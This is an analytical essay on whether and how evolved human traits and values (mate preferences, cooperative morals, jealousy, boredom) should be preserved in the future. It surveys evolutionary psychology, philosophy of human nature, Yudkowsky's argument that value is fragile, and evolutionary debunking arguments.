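The argument allows for several kinds of difference, most obviously between the sexes. Men and women have different reproductive organs and, on this theory, somewhat different mechanisms for jealousy, but they carry nearly all the same genes. A single gene on the Y chromosome switches between two sets of instructions that both sexes possess. In alligators, the temperature of the egg acts as the switch. A complex adaptation can therefore be universal among women and absent in men.

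One mechanism can also produce different behaviour in different circumstances. An ant larva becomes a worker or a queen depending on its diet, and Tooby and Cosmides suggest that a man who is less sought after than his wife may need less evidence than other men to become jealous. A person whose partner never gives grounds for jealousy may never feel it but still have the mechanism. Surveys of behaviour can therefore miss a trait that everyone has. They also cannot show whether people in a very different future would still have the experiences that people value now, because the mechanisms might survive with nothing to trigger them.

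A third kind of difference can last because it is rare. In a model that the biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973, animals compete for a resource worth *V*. "Hawks" fight for it until one of them is injured and loses *C*, and "doves" retreat from hawks and share with each other. When *C* is greater than *V*, neither type can take over. A lone hawk among doves wins every time, but hawks who mostly meet other hawks do worse than doves. The two types do equally well when the proportion of hawks is *V*/*C*, so if *V* is 2 and *C* is 10, one animal in five will be a hawk. Some researchers think psychopathy persists among humans in this way.

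Tooby and Cosmides accept that such mixtures can be stable, but they deny that a large set of genes could distinguish the types, because reproduction would scramble the set. A single genetic switch or a cue from the environment could distinguish them. They think cues will usually work better, since a person whose genes fixed an aggressive strategy at conception would be stuck with it even where aggression failed.

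Tooby and Cosmides argue persuasively about design, but people may care more about the settings. Two men can share the same machinery for anger while one is mild and the other beats his children, and many small genetic differences can add up to a difference that large. A future that kept the machinery but changed everyone's settings would preserve human nature as Tooby and Cosmides define it, but might be hard to recognise.

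### Courtship in 37 cultures and 45 countries

The theory also does not identify which traits are complex adaptations, and most of psychology's evidence comes from an unusual part of humanity. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan reported that 96 per cent of the subjects in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12 per cent of the world's population. They called these subjects WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Even simple perception can vary. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. The illusion strongly affected American students, but San foragers in the Kalahari hardly saw a difference. A researcher who tested only Americans might have taken the illusion for a fixed feature of human sight.

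*Sex differences in human mate preferences* (1989) was an early attempt to look further. David Buss surveyed 10,047 people in 37 samples from 33 countries about what they wanted in a husband or wife. He predicted that women would care more than men about a partner's earning capacity and ambition, because ancestral women needed help with raising children. He predicted that men would care more about youth and looks, as signs of fertility, and about chastity, because they could not be sure who had fathered a child. The answers fit his predictions about resources and fertility. For 27 of the countries, Buss also checked the answers against actual ages at marriage.

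Chastity was the exception. Men valued it more than women did in only 23 of the 37 samples, and the sexes did not differ in the rest. *International preferences in selecting mates* (1990), a companion analysis of the same survey, shows that the importance of chastity varied more across cultures than that of any other quality. Chinese respondents of both sexes thought it very important, while Swedes thought it hardly mattered. But both sexes ranked mutual attraction and a dependable character near the top. Someone deciding what to preserve could reasonably care more about those shared preferences than about the sex differences that made the survey famous.

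In 1999 the psychologists Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood suggested another explanation, that women may look for a partner with money because most societies have made it hard for them to earn their own. If so, the difference should shrink as women gain equality. Eagly and Wood reanalysed Buss's data and found some support for this. A later reanalysis, described in UT Austin's *Genders Differ Dramatically in Evolved Mate Preferences* (2015), considered many preferences together and found larger sex differences than earlier work had, even in Sweden and Norway.

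Kathryn Walter and her colleagues questioned 14,399 people for *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries* (2020). They confirmed that men more often preferred young, attractive partners and women more often preferred older ones with good financial prospects. In countries with more gender equality, couples were closer in age. Otherwise, neither gender equality nor the amount of infectious disease reliably predicted what people wanted.

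This is good evidence that the sex differences are widespread, and it counts against the simplest version of Eagly and Wood's theory. But no country in the sample has complete equality, and women everywhere grow up with some awareness that men tend to earn more. The surveys also record average differences in what people say they want, and many men care more about money than many women do.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

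Morals are closer to what most people would want a good future to keep. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting other people's property.

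Curry and colleagues used an archive of anthropologists' reports and chose 60 societies from six regions of the world. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages and the work of a trained anthropologist who had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. From these reports they collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and marked whether each one showed any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, went through the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three then settled their disagreements.

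"Is It Good to Cooperate?" found 962 moral judgements of cooperative behaviour in ethnographic records, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one anthropologist reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of the owner. Seven other ethnographic paragraphs about Chuuk described people approving of respect for property.

The near-perfect score is partly due to the method. The coders counted the mere mention of "property rights" as approval of property, and anthropologists are more likely to write down that people praise bravery than that they are indifferent to it. Curry and colleagues say they found no case of explicit indifference. They also recorded only whether a value was present, and their impression was that societies ranked the values very differently, with some putting the duty to take revenge above everything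 else and others putting the peace of the group first.

In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality covers much more than cooperation. People everywhere care about sexual conduct and the treatment of corpses, and outrage at a man who has had sex with a pig has little to do with whether he cooperates. Bloom also asked what would refute the theory, since some utilitarians deny that family ties have special moral weight and some anarchists reject deference to superiors. The seven values could still be widespread, but these objections show that preserving only those seven would leave out part of what people regard as morality, and that some thoughtful people would be glad to lose one or two of them.

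In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to count words and phrases linked to each value. "Gallant", for example, counted towards heroism and "split the difference" towards fairness. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each value appeared.

| Value | 60 societies, read by people | The same 60, read by computer | 196 further societies, read by computer |
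|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group loyalty | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (by computer, bravery or generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The program marked far too many paragraphs as being about family duty. Human readers had marked 138, while the program marked 579, only 110 of which were among the 138. Alfano and colleagues assume that the program overcounted about equally in the new societies, and infer that the values are roughly as common there as in the original 60. That is reasonable, but the extension adds less evidence than its size suggests.

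Its examples are more informative. One anthropologist wrote that the !Kung attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. Bedouin herders took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun parents encouraged their children to steal from other houses. Curry and colleagues' coding guide had defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". Many of these values may be universal only as rules for how people treat those they regard as insiders, and anyone preserving them would have to decide whether to keep that restriction too.

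Newer software has not removed the need for human readers. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (2026) reports that language models did worse than people at this kind of reading, even on features that human readers reliably agreed on. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and compared the answers with surveys of 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and gave stereotyped estimates for the others, especially those in the Middle East.

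### Minds that people learn from one another

Even a perfect survey would not show that people inherit a trait genetically, because every society might teach it. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, a summary of her 2018 book, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) argues that people learn from others many of the abilities that most distinguish them from other animals, including language, imitation and "mindreading", the ability to work out what others think and feel. She compares these abilities to reading, which is too recent to be a genetic adaptation. Literate adults nevertheless have specialised brain processes for recognising printed words, which they develop through being taught. Heyes calls such mechanisms gadgets and believes that cultures refine them as natural selection refines organs, by passing on the versions that attract the most learners.

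In Heyes's view, humans inherit a modest starter kit. They are friendlier than other apes, enjoy responses from other people, and have larger general capacities for learning and self-control. Newborns turn their heads further to follow three dark blobs arranged like a face than to follow the same blobs upside down. These small biases keep children's attention on the adults who can teach them.

Heyes distinguishes the two kinds of origin by comparing what children come to know with what their surroundings could have taught them. If the surroundings supply too little information, genes must have supplied the rest, but if they supply enough, the ability should vary with what people have had the chance to learn. Some evidence of this kind comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language from the 1970s onwards. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the first signers,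 by then adults, had few signs for mental states and were poor at predicting what a person with a false belief would do. Younger signers, who had more such signs, did better, and the first signers improved when they learned more of them.

Heyes would predict this, but an inherited ability might also need conversation to develop fully, as sight needs light. Her critics say she separates genes and culture too sharply and uses evidence from twins selectively. Tooby and Cosmides would add that any learning requires inherited machinery. Heyes accepts this but disagrees with them about how specialised that machinery is.

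The answer matters for preservation because a gadget could disappear in one generation if adults stopped passing it on, while an ability that depends on the genes of a whole species would take many generations to lose unless somebody edited them. If mindreading is a gadget, a gene bank would not preserve it, and children would need to spend enough time talking with people about what others think and feel.

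### Can a genome contain a value?

A similar dispute arises over values. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot directly give people complicated values. Genes can build taste receptors and connect them to the brain's reward system, because the location of both is predictable. But a child learns the concept of death, and the genome does not determine which brain cells will represent it, so genes cannot wire those cells to fear. Turner concludes that people must learn such values from experience, starting from simple inherited rewards and punishments such as sweetness and pain.

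Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist known for his work on sexual selection, replied in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that genomes evidently can shape what a creature wants, since animals had evolved preferences about food, mates and places to live long before there were humans. He also cited twin studies showing that people's political, religious and moral attitudes are substantially heritable.

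Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary. Doubling the difference between the two groups' correlations gives a rough estimate of heritability. If identical twins' scores on some attitude correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins' at 0.35, heritability is about 0.50. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49 per cent.

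Twin studies rule out the view that genes make no difference to values, but Turner need not hold that view. Robert Plomin and colleagues found in 1990 that the amount of television children watch is heritable, though no gene contains a representation of television. Genes could affect how restless a child is or how rewarding the child finds novelty, and the child would then learn from experience to watch more or less television. High heritability shows that people *differ* for genetic reasons. It cannot show that everyone has inherited the same value, as Tooby and Cosmides's example of legs makes clear.

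Miller's argument from other animals is stronger. Monkeys readily learn to fear snakes, which shows how genes can steer learning towards particular results. The argument does not establish that human genomes specify anything as abstract as a belief in equality. Newborns' interest in faces may similarly help them become attached to particular people. Preserving a value of this sort requires preserving both the inherited bias and the surroundings in which it usually develops.

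### Species without essences

In "On Human Nature" (1986), the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that there is no set of traits that makes someone human. If he is right, preserving humanity can't simply mean preserving such a set. In his view, a species is a lineage, something like a very large family, and people belong to it by descent. A child who never learns to speak is therefore as human as any other, while a creature from another planet would not be human even if it matched us in every respect. Some traits may be universal now, but evolution can remove any of them, so Hull was uneasy about basing human rights on them.

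On Hull's account, someone who wants to preserve humanity can aim to preserve the lineage and the people in it. That protects people who lack some typical trait. But our descendants could lose love, humour and curiosity and still be human, as long as the line of descent was unbroken. Someone who objects to that future has to explain why losing those traits would be bad, without claiming that humanity would have ended.

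Edouard Machery thought that Hull had refuted only one notion of human nature. In "A Plea for Human Nature" (2008), he defined human nature as the properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. By this definition, walking on two legs is part of human nature because most people do it and evolution explains why, even though some people cannot walk and birds also walk on two legs. The belief that water is wet is not part of it, since people learn that for themselves. Evolutionary psychologists study something close to human nature in this sense, and surveys can help establish which traits it includes.

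The definition has some awkward results for someone deciding what to preserve. A trait found in only one sex, such as the ability to bear children, is at best a doubtful entry on a list of what most humans share. If Heyes is right, language belongs on the list only if "evolution" includes cultural evolution, and then widespread religious customs may belong too. The list would also change with the population. If parents chose genes that removed grief from two-thirds of the next few generations, grief would no longer be part of human nature, and the definition would give no grounds for calling that a loss. Someone could avoid this by using today's list, but would then need a reason to prefer it to a later one.

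Machery's account is descriptive and does not claim that typical traits are good. Some moral philosophers judge human beings by what is natural to their species, but that requires a separate argument, and the tendency to favour one's own group over outsiders is about as typical as any trait in the surveys.

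## Whether an evolved function makes a trait worth keeping

A trait that people everywhere share, and that helped their ancestors, may still be a bad trait to have. Anyone who recommends keeping it has to get from facts about its history to a judgement of its worth. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals moved, without noticing, from describing what is the case to saying what people ought to do. He wanted them to explain how the second kind of statement could follow from the first. Philosophers call this difficulty the is-ought gap.

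Facts can support a moral conclusion when combined with a premise about value. The fact that a child will drown unless someone pulls her out does not by itself imply that anyone should, but the conclusion follows if we add that people should save drowning children when they can. An argument for preserving a trait also needs a premise about value, and a common one is that whatever is natural is good. Critics call this the appeal-to-nature fallacy. Goldin (2026) recounts in *Human Nature and the Transhuman* that John Stuart Mill asked whether people who took nature as their moral guide would also have us imitate storms, hurricanes and diseases.

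### Parental love and lethal jealousy

Defenders of evolved traits can reply that their argument does not apply to storms. Their premise might be that a trait is good if selection favoured it because it helped our ancestors. We can test this premise by comparing parents' love for their children with the jealousy that leads some men to kill their wives.

It is far from certain that lethal jealousy is an adaptation. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, in *Homicide* (1988), treated such killings mostly as a by-product of men's desire to control their wives. David Buss argued in *The Murderer Next Door* (2005) that selection had favoured some killing directly, partly because a man whose wife left him lost a mate and a rival gained one. If biologists proved Buss right, the argument would run as follows.

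1. Selection favoured parental love because it helped ancestors leave more surviving relatives.
2. Selection favoured lethal jealousy for the same reason.
3. Whatever selection favoured for that reason is good.
4. So parental love and lethal jealousy are both good.

Nobody would read the biologists' proof and decide that the killers had done well. But anyone who accepts the facts and rejects the conclusion about jealousy must also reject the premise that what selection favoured is good, and that premise was the argument's only support for parental love. Parental love is good because children need it and because most parents would count it among the best things in their lives. The same reasons apply to a man who loves an adopted child, although his love does nothing to spread his genes.

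The philosopher William FitzPatrick explains why a trait favoured by selection need not be good in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*. Such traits often benefit the animal that has them, but that benefit, like any harm to others, affects selection only through the spread of genes. If Buss is right, the wife's death affected selection only by changing the number of her husband's descendants.

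One could repair the premise by limiting it to traits that selection favoured and that also improve people's lives. But then a trait's effect on people's lives would justify keeping it, and its evolutionary history would add nothing to the justification.

### Foot and the good of a species

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the philosopher Philippa Foot developed a more sophisticated way to connect nature and goodness, based on the kind of creature a human being is. She began with plants and animals, using an idea from her student Michael Thompson. When a naturalist writes that the Asian elephant has four legs, the claim describes the species, not every elephant or even most of them. In *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, the philosopher Micah Lott imagines a disease that destroys elephants' legs. Even if no living elephant had four legs, it would still be true that the Asian elephant has four, and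 each sick animal would be missing something.

Only some typical features set a standard in this way. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only a heart that failed to pump would be defective. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head is merely unusual if it can feed, mate and raise its young. Foot therefore counted only features that play a part in the life of the species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) presents her argument about human beings roughly as follows.

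1. A living thing is good or defective, as a member of its species, according to how well it is equipped for the life characteristic of that species.
2. Human beings characteristically live by reasoning about what to do, and they depend on one another.
3. They cannot live that life well unless they keep promises, treat each other justly and help people in need.
4. So someone whose will does not respond to such considerations has a defect, as a blighted cactus does.

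This gives the right answer about the two traits. A man who kills his wife out of jealousy has a defective will, no matter how many other men would do the same. Foot also did not equate a good life with a fertile one. She regarded an inability to have children as a defect but thought people could reasonably choose not to have them, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good".

Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, argues that Foot should have used evolved function instead of her own notion of function. Researchers can test whether sparrows' mottled brown feathers evolved as camouflage, whereas Foot and Thompson gave no method for finding out which statements about a species' life are true.

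Millum then applies the biological notion of function to virtue. Deer could be faster, but longer legs and less fat would leave them with smaller stores of energy, so selection favours a compromise. It would do the same with honesty. Like returning favours, honesty benefits people when they deal with someone they expect to meet again, and seldom when they deal with a passing stranger. A human being who functioned as selection favoured would therefore keep promises to friends and business partners and break them to strangers when nobody could find out. If Foot's method used this notion of function, people would have to criticise one another for being kind to strangers or for failing to take advantage of the weak. Millum concludes that "healthy" and "morally good" are different kinds of judgement.

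Foot had anticipated part of this. She wrote that calling a trait an adaptation places it in the history of a species, while giving its function places it in the lives of individuals at a certain time. Her defenders add that biologists cannot learn from evolution what the characteristic human life is. This is a fair answer to Millum, but it makes Foot's theory much less useful to someone deciding which adaptations to preserve. If "function" means evolved function, cheating strangers meets the standard. If it means contributing to a good human life, people must know a good deal about what makes a life good before they can apply the standard. Evolutionary psychologists can still help by finding out what people need, for instance whether infants develop badly without a steady attachment to someone.

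The political scientist Larry Arnhart stayed closer to biology. In *Darwinian Natural Right* (1998), he argued that the good is what human beings generally desire, that evolution has given them at least twenty natural desires found in every society, and that societies are better or worse according to how well they satisfy these desires over a whole life. His list includes parental care and friendship, but also war. He used it to condemn slavery, which frustrates the desires of the enslaved. Arnhart relied on practical judgement to balance one desire against another. That is sensible, but whoever does the balancing needs some idea of which desires deserve more weight, and they can't decide this by asking which desires are natural, because all the desires on the list are.

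### Kass, Fukuyama and the defence against biotechnology

Writers who defend human nature against biotechnology often appeal to feeling rather than biology. Leon Kass, a physician who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005, argued against human cloning because people find it repugnant. He took widespread horror as evidence, though not proof, that something is wrong, and thought that those who dismissed it as timidity or superstition had to make their case. Kass drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who proposed that people find out what is essential to humanity by imagining its loss. Goldin compares two patients. One has an artificial heart, and few people think her descendants would no longer be human if they had one too. The other has a brain wirelessly connected to other brains or to an AI, which many people find frightening.

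But people have felt the same horror at things that were not wrong. Many white Americans once found marriage between black and white people repugnant, and thought it threatened something precious. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum traces disgust to an aversion that kept our ancestors away from rotting and infectious things, and suspects that the same brain circuits now make some people recoil from those who look different. Hers is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief or feeling loses its authority because of what caused it. Even without it, repugnance has been unreliable enough that Kass's evidence needs other support.

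Feelings about new technology also change quickly. Roache and Savulescu (2016), in *Enhancing Conservatism*, describe the doctor Raymond Vande Wiele, who objected so strongly to in vitro fertilisation that he sabotaged a colleague's attempt at it. A decade later he was co-director of a clinic that offered it. One of his two reactions must have been mistaken, and he could not tell which from the reactions themselves.

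The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that people have equal rights because they share a human nature. He thought governments should regulate biotechnology because it could change that nature in some people and not others. He called whatever entitles human beings to equal respect "Factor X", and described it as what remains when one takes away everything accidental about a person, such as skin colour, looks or talents. He conceded that there is no simple answer to what it is.

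Roache and Savulescu use the phrase for everything that writers like Kass fear losing, including wisdom, humility and parents' acceptance of the children they happen to have. They then imagine a drug that gives people more of these qualities, so anyone who still opposes it cannot be worried about losing them. Roache and Savulescu suggest that the opponent might think the drug dehumanising in itself, or might fear that it would give people too much humility or acceptance. The fear of excess is reasonable, but it depends on a view about how much humility is good, and we cannot settle that by describing human nature as it is.

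### Buchanan on good and bad in human nature

In *Human nature and enhancement*, the American philosopher Allen Buchanan (2008) answers the worries that changing human nature is wrong in itself and that people who changed it could no longer tell what is good. He concludes that arguments about changing people would be better without appeals to human nature.

1. Human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones.
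2. So the fact that a characteristic belongs to human nature does not show whether to keep it.
3. People already have a conception of the good, which they use when they judge some parts of human nature to be bad.
4. So they can decide what to keep by that conception, and the appeal to human nature adds nothing.

In a later book, *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Buchanan used the example of bias against outsiders. If evolution has left people inclined to think badly of anyone who is "not one of us", reducing that inclination might mean fewer wars, and the reasons for doing so would be the ordinary reasons for wanting fewer wars. He also compared human nature to a painter's canvas. A painter has to fit the picture to the canvas, but the size of the canvas is no reason to keep it if a larger one is available, and no reason to change it.

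Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, accept this about traits that are merely common. But they think "human nature" can also mean what they call human form, the way a human life goes when nothing interrupts or distorts it. Suppose a heart defect made nine in ten adults nap at three every afternoon. The nap would be typical, and education would not get rid of it, but it would not belong to human form because it results from a defect. Groll and Lott argue that bias against outsiders is like the heart defect, because calling something a bias implies that there is a correct way of judging people and that the biased person has departed from it.

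The comparison works only if one has already decided that the inclination is a bias. A biologist can describe it neutrally, as a tendency to trust familiar people more than strangers, and may find that, unlike a failing heart, it does what selection favoured it for. Calling it a malformation of the human mind requires a moral judgement about how people should treat strangers. Groll and Lott acknowledge that they give no account of what human form contains. They compare the concept to well-being, which obviously matters in decisions about changing people, even though people cannot settle any of those decisions by appealing to well-being alone. That is a reasonable defence of the concept, but anyone who wants to use it still has to do the work that Buchanan said they would.

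Buchanan's argument does not show that removing the bad traits would be easy or safe. He saw no reason to think that removing them would endanger the good ones enough to make it wrong, but this depends on how closely particular traits are connected. His argument also allows people to value some things because they already exist, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen thought they should, provided those things are valuable to begin with.

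Buchanan faces a harder question about where the conception of the good comes from. If it is a product of human nature, people who changed their nature might also change the standard they meant to judge the result by.

### A thousand shards of desire

Yudkowsky thinks that the standard does come from human nature, and that this is no reason to distrust it. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he wrote that selection for one thing, spreading genes, had splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". "Godshatter" is a word from Vernor Vinge's science fiction, and the god here is evolution. The shards include tastes for novelty, elegance and challenge, which make people find a life spent maximising their genes dull. Evolution therefore gave people the tastes that lead them to reject spreading genes as their aim, to which Yudkowsky responds "So what?" He uses evolution to explain human desires and doesn't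 claim that it justifies them.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky concluded that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail.

1. Selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it gave people many separate desires, which they now have for their own sakes.
2. People judge possible futures by these desires and have no other standard to judge by.
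3. For at least some of these desires, a future that left out what they aim at would seem nearly worthless, however well it satisfied all the others.
4. Minds that did not inherit human values would be very unlikely to have all of those desires.
5. So a future shaped by such minds would very probably be nearly worthless by human standards.

His main example is boredom. A powerful mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. In another example, a mind cares about feelings but not about whether they correspond to anything, so it keeps feeling that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. He also imagines a mind that makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

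A mind that never tried anything new would miss better options, but Yudkowsky argues that a mind can explore without disliking repetition or wanting novelty for its own sake. Suppose an activity is worth 8 each time, and an untried one has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. The untried activity has an expected worth of 1, so trying it loses 7 on average the first time. It brings an average gain of 0.2 on each later occasion, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the mind can switch to something better by 2. With more than 36 occasions left, including the first, a mind that wants only the highest total should try the new activity once. It will then know which activity is better and repeat that one for ever, whereas a human would soon get bored of it.

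If the world keeps changing, there is always something new to find out, so a mind with other goals will explore for longer. That weakens the example but does not ensure that variety survives, because such a mind would explore only as far as it expected exploring to serve those goals.

Others object that Yudkowsky is parochial, and that a galaxy full of strange creatures pursuing strange aims might be wonderful even if no human could understand it. He agrees that it might, and would be happy with such a future. But the wish for a strange and varied universe is a human wish, and a mind that wanted only paperclips would not share it. He thinks people who expect wonders to appear without anyone wanting them are relying on their own values without noticing.

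Kindness may depend on the particular way humans evolved. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that people wince at another's pain because their ancestors used their own brains as models to predict their neighbours'. Intelligent aliens who were better at arithmetic before they lived in large groups might instead have evolved to care about each relative in exact proportion to shared genes, and not at all about anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares also credit the decline of slavery partly to the Christian belief that God made all human beings, so not everything that people now value came from selection.

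How fragile value is depends on how the different goods combine, and we can't tell that from the imagined minds. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, considers the value of a future as a product of several factors. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1. If they multiply, a future that scores 0.9 on every factor is worth only about 0.35 of the best, and a single zero makes a future worthless. If they are averaged, the first future is worth 0.9, and so is one that scores 0 on one factor and 1 on the rest. Consciousness plausibly multiplies, since without it nobody would be there to benefit from anything else. A sense of humour seems more like something to average, because a future without it would be worse, but few people would call it worthless.

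The examples also involve a single mind that lacks some value and controls everything. Some people have no sense of humour, or are content to eat the same lunch every day for forty years, and their lives are worth living, partly because they live among people who are different. Losing a desire from one person in a hundred matters much less than losing it from the only mind with any power.

### Which desires survive reflection

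Yudkowsky's argument explains well why people want many things, but wanting something does not show that it matters. If people judge futures by the desires that evolution left them, their standards include the desire for revenge and a jealous man's desire to possess his wife. Anyone who kept every desire simply because it evolved would have to keep these as well.

Yudkowsky does not go that far. He wants the future to inherit people's "metamorals" as well as their morals, meaning the standards by which they change their minds about what is right. People do judge some of their desires by other desires. A man may hate his own jealousy because it frightens his wife, while few fathers who love their children wish they could stop. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about which desires to have a second-order desire. Second-order desires let people shorten the list without a standard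 from outside human nature, although this does not prove that the remaining desires are good. A moral realist, who believes that some things are good whatever anyone thinks, will say that a person can fully endorse a desire for something bad.

Reflection can also show that people value something other than the feeling itself. Nobody enjoys being bored, and if people could keep seeking variety out of curiosity alone, many would happily give up boredom. A future without it need not be repetitive. The example of the replayed experience shows that variety matters, and boredom matters because it drives people towards it. Jealousy may be similar. If Buller is right that it protects relationships, a couple might want to keep their attachment and their sense that losing it would be terrible, without the rage.

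The result of reflection depends on who reflects and when. Goldin discusses the philosopher Nicholas Agar's example of the "pod people" in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, who replace human beings and have quite different values. Someone about to become one would be horrified, but afterwards would see nothing to regret. Agar thinks the horror beforehand is a good reason not to change. Goldin points out that religious converts and adolescents also come to value things differently, and few people would forbid conversion or growing up.

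Different people might also end up with different lists. Some of the societies in Curry's survey put the duty of revenge above every other value, and not all their members would drop it after careful thought. Yudkowsky and Soares expect knowledge to settle some, but not all, disagreements. For example, the discovery that leaded petrol damaged children's brains helped politicians of rival parties agree to restrict it.

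That uncertainty is a reason to avoid removing a desire permanently from everyone, because people might learn too late that they needed it, but it doesn't justify tolerating the harmful things the desire makes people do. For example, countries that punish men for killing their wives out of jealousy have not had to decide whether people should go on feeling jealous.

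## Whether an evolutionary origin discredits a value

People sometimes trust a feeling less once they learn where it came from. Nussbaum traced disgust to the avoidance of infection in order to discredit it, and a critic could try the same with any evolved value. For example, most parents think they should do more for their own children than for a stranger's. If they think so only because ancestors who favoured their own children left more descendants, they would think so whether or not it was true. Someone deciding what a good future should preserve might then wonder whether to count this favouritism at all.

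### What an origin can show

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In the example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. Once you know about the pill, you have no reason to hold the belief until you find other evidence for it. The belief could still be true, and in fact one species of baobab grows wild in north-western Australia.

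Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form.

1. Someone believes that *p* because of a process X.
2. X does not track the truth about matters like *p*.
3. So that person's belief that *p* is unjustified.

The conclusion does not show whether *p* is true, and it does not support the opposite belief. If parents have no justification for thinking that they owe their own children more, it does not follow that they owe all children the same.

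Every belief has causes, so explaining what caused a belief does not by itself discredit it. Kahane mentions a medical theory that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that makes people loathe themselves. Even if the theory is right, Marx's readers should judge the reasons he gave. The disease would matter only if it explained his belief so completely that his reasons played no part. Beliefs about what is good for its own sake are more vulnerable to this kind of explanation, because people eventually run out of reasons for them and rely on how things strike them. Few people, for example, could give a further reason why pain is bad.

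Let *B* be the fact that nearly everyone believes *p*. Learning *B* multiplies the odds that *p* is true by P(*B* | *p*) / P(*B* | not *p*), which compares how likely people would be to believe *p* if it were true and if it were false. If selection would have given them the belief in either case, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Curry's survey found that people in dozens of societies approve of those who help their relatives. If selection explains their approval in this way, their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

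Kahane points out that by-products and chance genetic changes are no more likely than adaptations to lead people to the truth about value. Showing that a moral disposition is a by-product therefore does not help to defend it. Doubts about what jealousy or cheater detection evolved for also matter much less here than in an argument that uses a trait's function as a premise. The critic needs to show only that people inherit strong dispositions to value certain things and that the process that produced those dispositions was not sensitive to moral truth.

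### A dilemma for moral realists

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, applied this reasoning to everything people value, as an argument against moral realism.

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
2. According to realists, there are truths about value that do not depend on what anyone values, or would value after any amount of reflection.
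3. Either selection's influence had nothing to do with those truths, or it led people towards them.
4. If it had nothing to do with them, most of people's values are probably mistaken.
5. The claim that selection led people towards them is a poor scientific explanation.
6. So realists must either accept that people probably know very little about value, or give up realism.

As evidence of selection's influence, Street lists judgements that people make almost everywhere, for example that they have greater obligations to their own children than to strangers and that they should repay kindness. People could logically hold the reverse, but no society lives by the principle that one should harm those who have been kind. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them. On Street's account, selection favoured simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response,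 and these tendencies influence people's moral judgements, which are not themselves contained in genes. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, and the mothers soon mate with the killers. Street expects that if humans had evolved as lions did, their considered moral views would be very different.

If moral realism is true and selection had nothing to do with moral truth, our values could match that truth only by luck, as a boat left to the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. A realist can object that people have spent centuries correcting their values by reasoning about them. Street replies that people can only test some of their values against others. If all their values came from a process unrelated to the truth, the ones they use as tests are no more reliable than the ones they are testing. On a realist view, this also counts against the reflection that leads a man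 to hate his own jealousy.

The realist can say instead that ancestors who recognised moral truths did better, as ancestors who noticed predators did. Street thinks it is simpler to say that ancestors who judged that they should look after their children tended to do so, and so had more surviving children. This explanation works whether or not the judgement was true, whereas an explanation of why animals notice predators has to mention that predators eat them. Her explanation also covers people's tendency to treat outsiders worse, which a realist who rejects that tendency can hardly explain as recognition of a moral truth.

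Realists might also say that moral knowledge is a by-product of general intelligence, like the ability to do astrophysics. Street answers that a capacity to detect independent moral truths would have to be highly specialised, and so would be as unlikely as an eye to arise by accident. This reply is weaker than her others, because astrophysics is specialised too, and people do it with general abilities to reason and test ideas. But physicists can check a theory against observations, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be in ethics.

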